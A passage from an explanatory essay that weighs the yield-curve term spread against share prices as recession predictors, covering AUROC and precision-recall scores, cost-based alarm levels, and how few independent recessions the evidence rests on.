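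Berge notes that the two measures agree closely. They rank the indicators in the same order but give different impressions of the weaker one, the share index. Six months ahead, it has an AUROC of 0.71, which seems useful, but a pseudo R-squared of only 0.05.

Berge took a weighted average of models covering every combination of the 18 indicators. It scored 0.89 twelve months ahead, no better than the spread alone. He also built models by adding indicators in small steps, and these included share prices at every horizon except twelve months.

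A later Chicago Fed article, Kelley's *Which leading indicators have done better at signaling past recessions?* (2019), found other indicators ahead of share prices even at short horizons. Kelley tested 17 series, including the spread and the 12-month change in the S&P 500. The Conference Board's index of leading indicators was the best predictor up to nine months ahead, with an AUROC of 0.97 at one to three months. At 10 to 13 months, several indicators, including the spread, scored about equally. The spread was best from 14 to 24 months ahead, though its AUROC declined from 0.89 to 0.75 over that range. Kelley does not list share prices among the leaders at any horizon, but the Conference Board's index includes the stock market as a component. Kelley also used revised data, which may overstate that index's accuracy.

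In *What Predicts U.S. Recessions?* (2014), Liu and Moench began with the term spread and tested what other indicators add to it. The first column of scores in the table covers January 1959 to December 2011. For the other three columns, they fitted the models to data up to August 1985 and tested them on the years from then to 2011.

| Months ahead | Spread alone, 1959–2011 | Spread alone, 1985–2011 | With the spread six months earlier | With the S&P 500 as well |
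|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.562 | 0.765 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.775 | 0.674 | 0.794 | 0.900 |
| 12 | 0.865 | 0.858 | 0.883 | not in top three |
| 18 | 0.811 | 0.906 | 0.881 | not in top three |
| 24 | 0.693 | 0.853 | 0.808 | not in top three |

The S&P 500's return over the past year was the best of more than 20 possible additions for forecasts three and six months ahead. At longer horizons it was not among the top three, the only ones the paper reports. At 24 months the third-best addition scored 0.801, below the 0.808 without any addition, so adding the S&P 500 return must have made those forecasts worse.

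This is the strongest result for share prices in these comparisons, but it doesn't show how they perform alone, because Liu and Moench tested them only in combination with the spread. The test period also has only three recessions, totalling 34 months. For 25 of those months, the three-month-ahead forecast used share prices from a month already in recession. Much of the near-perfect score must therefore come from recognising recessions in progress.

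The result also shows that one-year returns can be useful at short horizons, even though they did worse than one-quarter returns in Harvey's growth regressions.

At three months, the spread alone has an AUROC of 0.672 over the whole period and 0.562 after 1985. Fitting a model to the spread doesn't change the order of its readings, so overfitting can't explain the difference between the two columns, and the later recessions must have been different. At 18 and 24 months the spread did better after 1985 than over the whole period, which suggests that it has been signalling recessions earlier. Liu and Moench suggest that its predictive power shifted around 1985, though three recessions are thin evidence for that.

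The most useful addition tested at 18 months was margin debt, the money investors owe their brokers for shares bought on credit. It raised the score from 0.881 to 0.934, but the spread alone scored 0.906, and the improvement over that was not statistically significant. Stock-market data may therefore contain some long-range information that share prices don't.

### A bond-market measure that beat the spread

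A company has to pay more than the Treasury to borrow, partly because it might default. The excess bond premium is what remains of this extra yield after subtracting the estimated compensation for expected default losses. Puglia and Tucker (2020), in *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting*, describe it as a measure of investors' appetite for risk. They cite work by Favara and colleagues showing that the power of company-bond yields to predict recessions comes from this premium.

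Pike and Vazquez-Grande (2019) compared the premium with the term spread in *Out-of-Sample Performance of Recession Probability Models*, a Federal Reserve note. They refitted their probit models every month and made forecasts from March 1978 to August 2018. One set of forecasts was for any recession in the next 12 months, including one already under way. For the other set, they left out every recession month after the first, so the models had to predict the move from expansion into recession.

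| Indicator | AUROC, in recession within 12 months | AUROC, entering recession within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Term spread | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Excess bond premium | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The premium beat the spread in the first test and lost badly in the second. The note's 95 percent intervals for the first test are 0.63–0.76 for the spread and 0.72–0.83 for the premium, which are probably too narrow because neighbouring months are not independent. During a recession, rate cuts make the spread indicate low risk while nervous investors keep the premium high, so months in the middle of a recession count against the spread and in favour of the premium. The second test is the relevant one for early warning, and in that test the premium adds nothing to the spread.

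Pike and Vazquez-Grande did not test a stock index, so the evidence on whether share prices carry the same information is indirect. There is good reason to expect some overlap, because investors who become less willing to bear risk will pay less for both shares and company bonds. The timing is also similar, since share prices fall most steeply after a recession has begun. In Berge's data, the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, also does best in the current month, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.46 at twelve months.

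But the premium on company debt and share prices are probably not interchangeable, since the later study by Berge and two colleagues favoured the premium over share returns at twelve months. A proper test would put both in one model and leave out months already in recession. Even if they were near-substitutes, that would be weak evidence for share prices as an early warning, because the premium itself scores 0.59.

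### What a high AUROC can hide

Lahiri and Yang (2023) argue in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts* that when an event is rare, a good AUROC makes a forecast look better than it is. They used the daily term spread from January 1962 to November 2021 to predict whether a recession would start in the next 12 months, which was the case for 13.3 percent of days. The AUROC was 0.913, which is excellent by the usual standards. The table shows their results at four alarm levels.

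| Alarm if the spread is at or below | Hit rate | False-positive rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 50% | 4% | 37% |
| 0.15 | 59% | 6% | 41% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 14% | 54% |
| 0.91 | 92% | 25% | 64% |

At the highest of these levels, the spread gives an alarm on 92 percent of the days before a recession and on only a quarter of the other days. Because the other days are much more common, 64 percent of the alarms are false, even though the result looks good on the ROC curve.

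Lahiri and Yang therefore add the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, or one minus the false-alarm ratio, and recall is another name for the hit rate. The curve plots precision against recall as the alarm level moves, and leaves out the days when the indicator correctly gave no alarm. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all hit rates, and for the spread it is 0.585. An indicator with no skill would score about 0.133, the base rate, so the spread is clearly informative, but 0.585 looks much less impressive than 0.913.

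They think low precision explains why professional forecasters seem to neglect the spread, a puzzle Rudebusch and Williams raised in 2009. This could be true of forecasters who want to catch nine recessions in ten. It's less convincing for those who would settle for fewer, since 63 percent of the alarms were right at an alarm level of zero.

Billakanti and Shin also prefer the precision-recall area, because they say a model can do well in long expansions and poorly in short recessions and still get a high AUROC. This slightly overstates the problem. Every pair in the AUROC contains one recession period, so a model that ranks recession periods badly gets a low score however many expansion periods there are. But a high AUROC can hide the number of false alarms.

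The main argument for the AUROC is that it doesn't depend on the base rate, as Kelley points out. This makes it easier to compare results across periods or forecasts in which recessions are more or less common. The precision-recall area does depend on the base rate. Lahiri and Yang report areas of 0.379 for recessions starting within 6 months, 0.585 for 12 months and 0.682 for 18 months. Part of that rise comes from the longer window, which contains more days that count as a hit, and not from the spread.

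The objection also has less force when we compare two indicators over the same months. If one has a lower false-positive rate at every hit rate, it also has higher precision at every hit rate, so ROC and precision-recall curves rank the two indicators the same way. The rankings can differ only if the ROC curves cross. In the ten invented quarters, the spread and share prices tie on AUROC, but average precision is 67 percent for the spread and 42 percent for share prices. The spread scores higher because its strongest signal was right, while the two strongest signals from share prices were wrong.

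It seems reasonable to rank indicators by AUROC, but a mistake to assume from an AUROC of 0.9 that most alarms will be right. The AUROC also counts alarm levels that nobody would choose. More than half of the term spread's AUROC of 0.913 comes from levels that would set off the alarm on over half of all quiet days.

### Choosing a level from costs

Eventually a user has to pick one alarm level, and the right one depends on what mistakes cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability of recession. Staying quiet has an expected cost of pM, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

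p > F / (F + M)

If a miss causes the same loss as a false alarm, the alarm level is 50 percent. If it causes four times the loss, the level is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. The rule assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated and that correct forecasts cause no loss. Preparing for a recession usually costs something even when one arrives, so M should be the extra loss from being unprepared.

In the New York Fed's equation, a recession probability of 20 percent corresponds to a term spread of 0.49 percentage points. The equation gives a probability of 15.2 percent for July 2027, which would justify an alarm only for someone who loses at least 5.6 times as much from a missed recession as from a false alarm.

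Lahiri and Yang's counts show how much the choice of alarm level matters. The next table gives the total loss from mistakes at each level, counting one day's false alarm as 1.

| Alarm if the spread is at or below | Missed days | False-alarm days | Cost if M = F | Cost if M = 4F | Cost if M = 10F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm ever | 2,104 | 0 | 2,104 | 8,416 | 21,040 |
| 0.00 | 1,056 | 604 | **1,660** | 4,828 | 11,164 |
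| 0.15 | 867 | 853 | 1,720 | 4,321 | 9,523 |
| 0.50 | 427 | 1,980 | 2,407 | **3,688** | 6,250 |
| 0.91 | 165 | 3,425 | 3,590 | 4,085 | **5,075** |

If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, zero is the best of these levels, but it reduces the total harm from both errors by only 21 percent compared with ignoring the spread. If a miss is four times as bad, the best level is 0.50, which is very close to the level from the New York Fed's equation and reduces the total by more than half. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best level is 0.91. The usual practice of waiting for an inversion therefore suits people who consider a false alarm about as bad as a miss, and probably few banks or governments do.

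Some researchers choose the alarm level with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-positive rate. For forecasts 12 months ahead, Kelley puts this level at a spread of 0.94, where the hit rate is 88 percent of recession months and the false-positive rate is 19 percent. At a level of zero, the rates are 57 and 5 percent. Lahiri and Yang's 0.91 comes from the same method.

Giving equal weight to the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is not neutral, because days outside recession are far more common than recession days. In Lahiri and Yang's data, it treats one missed recession day as being as bad as 6.5 false-alarm days. Under the cost rule, that means raising the alarm whenever the probability of recession is above the base rate of 13.3 percent. A user who thinks a missed day is less serious than that should choose a lower spread as the alarm level.

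### When the curves cross

The relative harm of false alarms and missed recessions can also decide which indicator to use. In the ten invented quarters, the sensible choices are an alarm at a spread of −0.8, at a spread of 0.9, or when share prices have fallen by at least 5 percent.

| | Spread at −0.8 | Spread at 0.9 | Share prices at −5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4 | 2 |
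| Cost if M = F | **1** | 4 | 2 |
| Cost if M = 4F | 4 | 4 | **2** |

A firm that loses as much from cancelling a good investment as from being caught by a recession should use the spread with a strict alarm level, which misses one recession but gives no false alarms. A bank that loses four times as much from a miss as from a false alarm should use share prices, which catch both recessions with half the false alarms that the spread would need. Share prices become the better choice once a miss costs more than twice as much as a false alarm.

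Both users are right, but neither could have identified the better indicator for their purpose from a single score. The term spread and the stock-price index have the same AUROC, and the precision-recall area is larger for the spread, which is the wrong indicator for the bank.

If one indicator's curve lies above the other's along its whole length, that indicator is the better choice, however harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. Pike and Vazquez-Grande report that the bond premium's curve dominates the spread's in their first test, so the premium is the better of the two for that forecast.

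## How much a handful of recessions can prove

Lahiri and Yang's daily data on the term spread include 2,104 days that fell less than a year before a recession began, but those days come from only eight recessions. Daily readings give about 20 times as many observations as monthly ones but add no recessions. When a study treats every day, month or quarter as separate evidence, its results look more certain than they are.

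### Hundreds of months, nine recessions

Recession months come in runs. Between January 1960 and November 2026, the US economy entered recession nine times and left it nine times, so a forecast of "no change" every month would have been wrong in only 18 of 802 months. Once we know whether the economy was in recession in one month, the next month adds little information.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate an average equally well. If each month depends only on the one before it, the formula is

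effective sample size = n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between neighbouring months. For US recessions r is 0.8925, so the 803 months are worth about 46 independent ones. Treating the months as independent gives the 12 percent base rate a standard error of about one percentage point. With 46 effective months it is about five points.

The effective sample size depends on what we want to estimate. For the hit rate, it is nine, the number of recessions, because an indicator can catch or miss each one only once.

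Overlapping forecasts add to the problem. A four-quarter-ahead forecast made in early 1973 and another made three months later were both exposed to the oil embargo that October. If the embargo made one forecast wrong, it probably made the other wrong too. Estrella and Mishkin expect such linked errors whenever the horizon is longer than the gap between observations.

Neighbouring monthly forecasts of "a recession at any time in the next 12 months" share 11 of their 12 months. The two-month recession of 2020 therefore makes the outcome "yes" for 13 consecutive forecasts. Partly to avoid this overlap, King, Levin and Perli (2007), in *Financial Market Perceptions of Recession Risk*, forecast the state of the economy exactly 12 months ahead. That removes the shared outcomes, but the errors of neighbouring forecasts are still related.

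### What the Newey-West correction repairs

The ordinary formula for a standard error assumes that the error in one quarter has nothing to do with the error in the next. Estrella and Mishkin use a correction by the economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, which also counts the covariance between errors in nearby quarters. Errors j quarters apart get the weight

1 − j / (m + 1)

up to a maximum distance of m quarters. If m is 3, errors one, two and three quarters apart get weights of 75, 50 and 25 percent. When neighbouring errors tend to go the same way, the standard error rises and the t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error, shrinks. The coefficients and the forecasts stay the same.

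The correction fixes a real fault, and both indicators remain significant at the 1 percent level four quarters ahead. The corrected in-sample t-statistics are −4.57 for the term spread and −2.65 for the NYSE index.

But the correction estimates the covariances from the same few recessions, six in this case, and the theory behind it applies to large samples. The results for eight quarters ahead suggest that this matters. At that horizon the two indicators fit about equally badly, with pseudo R-squareds of 0.031 and 0.030, and without the correction each would have a t-statistic of about 2 in absolute value. The correction reduces the spread's to 1.63, which is not significant, and raises the share index's to 3.10, which is significant at 1 percent. It seems more likely that the estimated covariances are unreliable than that rising share prices warn of recession two years later, which a t-statistic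 of 3.10 would make nearly certain.

The t-statistics also don't show which indicator is better, because they test only whether each one has any predictive value. The main evidence for the comparison is the out-of-sample scores, and Estrella and Mishkin say that no strict significance test is available for those.

### Narrow intervals around the AUROC

Published AUROCs often come with standard errors or 95 percent intervals, and these tend to be narrow. Liu and Moench use a formula by Hanley and McNeil:

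variance = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (E − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × E)

A is the AUROC, R is the number of recession months, and E is the number of other months. Q₁ is A/(2 − A) and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A). The formula comes from medical statistics, where every case is a different patient. Here the cases are months, many of them from the same recession.

The table shows how much this matters for Berge's results at 12 months, where the spread scored 0.89 and share prices 0.58. It applies the formula twice, first counting each month as a case and then counting each whole recession or expansion as one case.

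| | Months as cases | Recessions and expansions as cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recession cases | 71 | 6 |
| Other cases | 403 | 6 |
| Standard error, spread | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Standard error, share prices | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Difference of 0.31 divided by its standard error | 6.7 | 1.6 |

With months as cases, chance could practically never produce a gap this large. With episodes as cases it would do so about 12 percent of the time. The second count is too strict, because the readings before the first and last months of a long recession can be very different, so the truth probably lies somewhere in between. (Both columns ignore any correlation between the two scores.)

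The Federal Reserve's *Unpredictable Recessions, Accessible Data* gives the spread an AUROC of 0.877, with a 95 percent interval of 0.840 to 0.913, for November 1971 to January 2019, a period with six recessions. Each forecast covers four quarters, here from one to five quarters ahead, according to the accompanying Federal Reserve (2021) note. The interval extends 0.036 either side of the estimate, and the Hanley-McNeil formula gives 0.039 if all 567 months count as separate cases. The interval therefore seems to reflect the number of months rather than the number of recessions.

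The same data include a shorter sample that starts in July 1981 and has at most four recessions. In that sample, the spread has an AUROC of 0.911 at its best horizon, with an interval of 0.878 to 0.944. This interval is slightly narrower than the one from six recessions because the formula gives a smaller variance as the AUROC approaches 1, and with so many months in the sample, losing two recessions barely widens it.

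Lahiri and Yang (2018), in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves With Serially Dependent Data*, confirmed in simulations that the usual intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, especially when neighbouring observations were strongly related. Their own method allows for this dependence and did fairly well in limited samples. It should give more reliable intervals, although it still has to estimate the strength of the dependence from the recessions available.

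### Counting recessions instead of months

We can avoid these difficulties by going back to whole episodes. The spread caught eight of nine recessions. An exact 95 percent interval for its true hit rate, p, runs between two limits. At the lower limit, an indicator would catch eight or more of nine only 2.5 percent of the time:

9p⁸(1 − p) + p⁹ = 0.025, so p = 0.52

At the upper limit, it would catch eight or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time:

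1 − p⁹ = 0.025, so p = 0.997

The record is therefore compatible with an indicator that misses anywhere from almost none to almost half of all recessions. Even if it had caught all nine, the lower limit on its hit rate would have been 66 percent. Estimating a hit rate of about 89 percent to within ten points either way would take about 38 recessions, or some 280 years at the pace since 1960.

The 20 percent rule for share prices caught two of nine recessions, which gives an interval of 3 to 60 percent for its hit rate. The false-alarm ratios are just as uncertain. The ratio for the spread was two out of ten, with an interval of 3 to 56 percent, and the ratio for share prices was four out of ten, with an interval of 12 to 74 percent.

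The two intervals for the hit rate overlap, but this doesn't mean that the indicators could easily be equally good, because both faced the same recessions. Recessions that both caught or both missed favour neither indicator. If the two were equally good, each of the others would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go to the spread or to share prices. In the episode table the spread alone caught six recessions (those that followed the peaks of 1969, 1980, 1981, 1990, 2007 and 2020), and share prices alone caught none. The chance of six tosses all landing the same way is

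p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

and for five tosses it is 0.06. Six to nil is therefore the smallest clean sweep that passes the usual 5 percent test. The result also depends heavily on the counting rules:

| Counting rule | Caught by the spread only | Caught by share prices only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fall, late alarms count as misses | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| The same, without the 2020 recession | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
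| The same, with a 12-month deadline | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% fall, late alarms count as hits | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% fall | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Only the first version passes. If share prices alone predicted one future recession, the count would change from 6–0 to 6–1 and p would rise to 0.13.

The last row is a tie because the spread and the 10 percent rule each caught eight of nine recessions, though the spread missed 1960 and the rule missed 1981. The spread's advantage is that only two of its ten alarms were false, compared with 20 of the rule's 31. If the alarms were all independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. But falls in share prices cluster, so 3 percent is probably too low.

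The paired test is a version of McNemar's test, which Puglia and Tucker use to compare forecasting methods. If B is the number of cases that only the first method got right and C the number that only the second got right, the statistic is

(|B − C| − 1)² / (B + C)

McNemar's test has been applied to 558 months of forecasts. Suppose one method alone was right in 30 months and the other alone in 10. The test statistic is then 9.0 and p is 0.003, which looks decisive. But if those 30 months all came from two recessions, the evidence would be closer to two cases favoring the first method and none favoring the second.

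### Searching many indicators

The arithmetic so far assumes that we chose the indicators before looking at their records. In practice, researchers often try dozens and report the best. An indicator that is on alarm at random 30 percent of the time has a 9 percent chance of catching both of two recessions. Among 54 such indicators, about five would catch both.

King and colleagues tested 54 financial variables, ranging from term spreads to silver prices, on monthly data from 1988 to 2007. That period included two complete recessions, those of 1990–91 and 2001. They tried each variable alone and then all 1,431 possible pairs. The best single variable was a credit spread, the extra yield on ten-year bonds of companies with a high (AA) credit rating. The best pair combined a similar five-year credit spread with the 10-year minus 2-year term spread.

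To compare models they used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a high likelihood and penalises extra coefficients:

BIC = −2 ln L + K ln T

L is the likelihood, K is the number of coefficients and T is the number of months. The exponential of half the difference between two models' BICs approximates the odds between them. By this measure, the best credit spread was 5,000 times as likely as the best term spread to be the right model, and the best pair was more than half a million times as likely as the best credit spread alone.

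Such odds are hard to believe from 16 recession months. The likelihood treats the months as independent, but they came from two recessions of eight consecutive months each. If eight months of one recession carry only as much information as one independent month, we should divide the logarithm of the odds by eight. Half a million to one then becomes about five to one, and 5,000 to one becomes about three to one. This adjustment is crude, but it shows how much of the apparent certainty could come from treating each month as independent evidence.

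As precautions, King and colleagues chose prior probabilities that gave pairs no advantage just for being numerous, and they ran out-of-sample tests. In those tests, all of the 25 best pairs would have given the 2001 recession a probability above 50 percent. But the researchers had picked those 25 for their fit over the whole period, including 2001, and the models tested on 2001 were fitted to data with only one earlier recession.

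They also counted the yield-curve inversion of 2006 as a failure of the term spread, since no recession had arrived by April 2007. Their credit-and-term-spread pair had correctly indicated a low risk for those months. But the next recession began in January 2008, so the spread's apparent failure turned out to be an early warning. The sample contained two recessions, and one more could change the assessment of a whole class of indicators.

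Stock and Watson's leading index was a more painful example, because it was tested after publication. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1992) examined what had gone wrong. The index did well until the summer of 1990. In June it forecast that their measure of current activity would fall at an annual rate of 0.4 percent over the next three months, and the measure fell by 0.8 percent. The index then missed the sharp declines of October and November. Stock and Watson blamed this partly on its financial variables, because monetary policy had not been particularly tight before this recession.

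They then looked at 45 indicators and found that almost none had forecast the 1990 recession. The few that did had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. Someone choosing indicators in 1992 could therefore pick ones that had worked earlier but just failed, or ones that had just worked but had a poor earlier record, and neither choice looks safe.

The commercial paper spread, one component of the index, shows how a good in-sample fit can mislead. It is the gap between the interest rates on companies' short-term debt and on Treasury bills. In Estrella and Mishkin's data, the spread was a significant in-sample predictor one quarter ahead, with a pseudo R-squared of 0.103, but its out-of-sample score was negative at every horizon.

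### Testing on whole recessions

The simplest check is to leave out one recession at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. It hardly changes for the spread's hit rate, which is always seven or eight out of eight. The paired comparison is more fragile, because dropping any one of the six recessions that decide it raises p from 0.03 to 0.06.

Researchers can also fit a model to eight recessions and test it on the ninth, repeating this until each recession has served as the test. The nine tests are not independent, because any two of the models share seven of the eight recessions they were fitted to. Some tests also use later recessions to predict earlier ones, such as 2008 to predict 1970, which no forecaster could have done at the time.

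Another method is to resample whole business cycles. A computer draws nine cycles at random from the nine on record, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score, repeating the process thousands of times. This keeps each recession's months together, which avoids counting a long recession as many short ones. For the spread's hit rate, the method gives an interval of about 67 to 100 percent. This is narrower than the exact interval because the draws can only repeat recessions that have already happened. If the spread had predicted all nine recessions, every draw would give 100 percent and the interval would have no width.

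Puglia and Tucker used up to nine indicators to forecast whether a recession would occur in any of the next 12 months, and compared the probit model with five machine-learning methods. When they split the data for testing, they kept each business cycle whole and the cycles in chronological order. The usual test shuffles the months into five groups, fits each method on four and tests it on the fifth. The months just before and after a test month are then often in the fitting data, so a flexible method can do well by matching the test month to its neighbours.

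They therefore divided 1972–2019 into seven business cycles, fitted the models to the first three and tested them on the fourth, then added the fourth to the fitting data and tested them on the fifth, and so on. The table gives the average share of correct forecasts for four of the methods. Random forest and LightGBM combine many decision trees.

| Method | Shuffled months | Whole cycles in order |
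|---|---|---|
| Probit | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| Neural network | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| LightGBM | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Random forest | 92.6% | 85.4% |

The probit model ranked last of the six methods in the first test but first in the second. Much of the complex methods' advantage must have come from access to data from the neighbouring months. When each indicator was used alone, the term spread also beat growth in the S&P 500 in the whole-cycle test, although four other indicators, including the Conference Board's leading index, beat the spread.

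This is a better test but still a small one, since only three of the four test cycles contained a recession. Because the last had none, Puglia and Tucker could not calculate an AUROC for it and used the share of correct forecasts instead. By the NBER's dates, someone who always forecast "no recession" would have averaged about 84 percent correct over the same four cycles, only four points below the probit model. The 2020 recession also began within 12 months of the last four months in their data, although they treated the last cycle as having no recession.

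A longer history doesn't necessarily give many more tests, because some of the recessions must be used to fit the models. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) uses US data that start in 1929. By January 1978 the data included nine recessions, but the method could complete only one test, on the recession of 1973–75.

Using few predictors also helps, since a model with fewer coefficients has fewer ways to fit chance patterns. When Puglia and Tucker added up to 11 mostly uninformative or redundant series to their nine indicators, every method became less accurate in the whole-cycle test. The measured loss was much smaller when the months were shuffled. But even a model with one predictor can fit by chance if somebody tried 50 predictors and kept the best one.

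### The case for trusting the spread

People who trust the spread have three good replies to all this. One is that probabilities use information that hits and misses discard. In Estrella and Mishkin's out-of-sample test four quarters ahead, the pseudo R-squared was 0.295 for the spread and 0.016 for the share index. These values imply that what happened was more than 400,000 times as probable under the spread's forecasts as under the index's. This figure again treats quarters as independent. The 14 recession quarters came from four recessions, an average of 3.5 quarters each, and dividing the logarithm of the ratio by 3.5 reduces the ratio to about 40 to one. That is still respectable evidence, and stronger than a score of four recessions to nil, which has a p-value of 0.13.

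Share prices do less well on the same test. They had the better score one quarter ahead, but the adjustment reduces the odds in their favour from about 70 to one to only about three to one. So the spread's advantage a year ahead has much better support than the share index's advantage one quarter ahead.

A second reply is that theory came before the search. Harvey began with an argument about what investors want to own in a recession, rather than picking the spread from a list of 54 variables. This is fair, although the 10-year and 3-month rates and the alarm level of zero didn't come from the theory. Estrella and Mishkin tried several other pairs of maturities and found that this pair did best out of sample. The others gave similar results, so this choice probably didn't make the spread look much better than it is. But there is also a theory behind share prices, and commentators were already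 using them to predict recessions when Samuelson made his joke in 1966. Having a theory first therefore helps defend both indicators against the charge of selection, without favouring either.

The strongest reply is Harvey's 2022 point that an inversion had come before each of the four recessions since he submitted his 1990 article. If alarms covered a random 30 percent of the time, the chance of catching all four would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. The spread's alarms covered less time than that. If each alarm stays in force for its first month and the next 18, they covered about 18 percent of the months from January 1990 to August 2022, which lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent.

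Harvey named the indicator in advance, which matters a great deal. If someone had picked the best of 54 useless and unrelated indicators afterwards, each with alarms covering 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one had caught all four recessions would be about 35 percent.

Two of the four recessions are doubtful tests, however. The curve inverted ahead of the 1990 recession in 1989, before Harvey submitted the article, and the pandemic caused the 2020 recession. If we drop 1990, random alarms covering 30 percent of the time would have a 2.7 percent chance of catching all three remaining recessions. If we drop both, the chance of catching the remaining two is 9 percent.

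A list of the recessions an indicator predicted also leaves out its false alarms. *Evaluating a Leading Indicator*, a paper from George Washington University, found that the spread predicted every recession but also gave many false signals. With the alarm level set at zero, the spread gave no false alarms between 1990 and Harvey's article of September 2022, but one began two months later.

Under the 20 percent rule, share prices caught only one of Harvey's four recessions, the one in 2001. Random alarms covering 30 percent of the time would catch at least one of the four in 76 percent of cases. The next table extends the comparison to all nine recessions since 1960. It uses the earlier rules, so each alarm covers 19 months.

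| Alarm | Share of months covered | Recessions caught | Expected by chance | Probability of doing at least as well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread below zero | 24% | 8 of 9 | 2.1 | 1 in 14,000 |
| S&P 500 down 20% | 24% | 2 of 9 | 2.1 | 67% |
| S&P 500 down 10% | about 56% | 8 of 9 | 5.1 | about 5% |

The 56 percent figure is calculated as if the falls of 10 percent were scattered at random. They cluster, so probably their alarms covered less time and the record is a little better than it appears in the last row.

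Nine recessions are therefore enough to show that the spread has some predictive value. Even the best of 54 useless indicators would have only about a 0.4 percent chance of matching its record. But the sample is too small to tell whether the spread's true hit rate is 60 or 95 percent.

A 20 percent fall in share prices did no better as an early warning than alarms placed at random, but it is clearly related to recessions. Six of the ten alarms came in the month of a business-cycle peak or the seven months after it, and these periods make up only 9 percent of all months. Alarms placed at random would fall there six or more times out of ten about once in 13,000 tries. The seven-month cutoff was chosen with hindsight, so the real odds are less extreme, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred for luck to be a plausible explanation.

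## Adding recessions from other countries and earlier periods

Estimating the spread's hit rate to within ten percentage points would take about 38 recessions, and the United States has had nine since 1960. Other countries could supply the rest. *Does the Term Structure Predict Recessions?* (Bernard and Gerlach, 1996 working paper, published in a journal in 1998) lists 34 recessions that began in eight industrial countries between 1973 and 1992. Going back to 1871 would raise the US total from nine to 30, by the NBER's dates.

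The extra recessions make the comparison more precise only if the indicators work in other countries and periods as they do in the modern United States, "recession" means the same thing in every list, and each recession is an independent test. None of these assumptions holds fully, and the third is probably the furthest from true.

### Recessions that arrive together

Of the 34 recessions, 27 were part of three international downturns, in 1973–75, 1979–82 and 1989–93. All eight countries were in recession at once in the last two quarters of 1974. A method that predicted a recession in one country would probably have predicted recessions in most of the others, for much the same reasons.

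A standard formula shows what this costs. If m countries go through the same downturn, and the correlation between any two countries' results (hit or miss) is r, then

effective number of tests = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0.5, ten countries in the 2008 downturn count as 10/5.5, or 1.8 tests. A hundred countries would count as 1.98, and no number of countries would count as more than two. If r is 0.2, the ten countries count as 3.6 tests.

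There are too few recessions to measure r well, but the indicators do move together across countries. In *Dynamic Probit Models and Financial Variables in Recession Forecasting*, Nyberg (2008) reports a correlation of 0.33 between the US and German term spreads from 1971 to 2007, and of 0.53 between the two countries' monthly share returns. Foreign data therefore probably add less new evidence about share prices than about the spread.

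Countries also affect one another. Ahmed and Chinn (2023), in *Do Foreign Yield Curves Predict U.S. Recessions and GDP Growth?*, averaged the term spreads of Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. From 1979 to 2021, this average predicted US recessions within the next year better than the US spread did, with a McFadden pseudo R-squared of 0.13 against 0.09. They suggest that a narrower US spread leads to narrower spreads and slower growth abroad, which reduces demand for US exports. If so, British and Canadian recessions result partly from US conditions and are not fully independent of the US recessions already in the sample.

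Japan is an extreme case. Bernard and Gerlach's pseudo R-squared for predicting Japanese recessions four quarters ahead rose from 0.006 with Japan's own spread to 0.322 when they added Germany's. The two countries' recessions tended to coincide, and Bernard and Gerlach don't believe that German interest rates cause Japanese recessions. The German spread missed the Japanese recession of 1985–86, which Germany did not share.

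### What counts as a recession

Bernard and Gerlach wanted the same definition of recession for every country, so that differences in definition would not be mistaken for differences in predictive power. They used recession dates from Artis and colleagues, who applied a rule modelled on the NBER's method to industrial production alone.

Even a uniform rule can identify different conditions in different countries. By these dates, the Netherlands was in recession for half of all quarters from 1977 to 1993. A condition that Dutch industry was in half the time is not a recession in the NBER's sense. Germany was in recession for 36 percent of quarters from 1972 to 1993, and the United States for 25 percent of the same period, compared with 18 percent by the NBER's own dates.

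The rule also changes the US record by putting the economy in recession by June 1989, more than a year before the NBER does. The spread first averaged below zero that same month, so its signal no longer leads the 1990 recession by 13 months and counts as a late alarm instead of a hit.

Goodhart, Mills and Capie (2019), in *The Slope of the Term Structure and Recessions*, tried two definitions of recession on British data from 1822 to 2016. The first counts the months when output is falling relative to its trend, from a peak to the next trough, and the second counts the months when output is below its trend. For 1822–1913, the spread significantly predicted the falling months at every horizon from 2 to 18 months. It had no significant relation to the below-trend months, and its coefficient had the wrong sign. Between the wars, the spread again did not predict the below-trend months, and it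 predicted the falling months only 5 to 10 months ahead.

This is probably because output often stays below trend well into a recovery, when the spread is already wide. Whether the British evidence supports the spread at all therefore depends on which definition is used.

The definition that works is looser than the NBER's because it counts any fall in output relative to trend as a recession. British output growth averaged about 2.2 percent a year before 1914, so a year of 1 percent growth would qualify. Under a similar rule, the US spread's false alarm of 1966 might well count as a hit, since growth slowed sharply in 1967. The British dates are also rough, because only annual output figures exist before 1914 and Goodhart and colleagues had to interpolate the months.

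### The two indicators abroad

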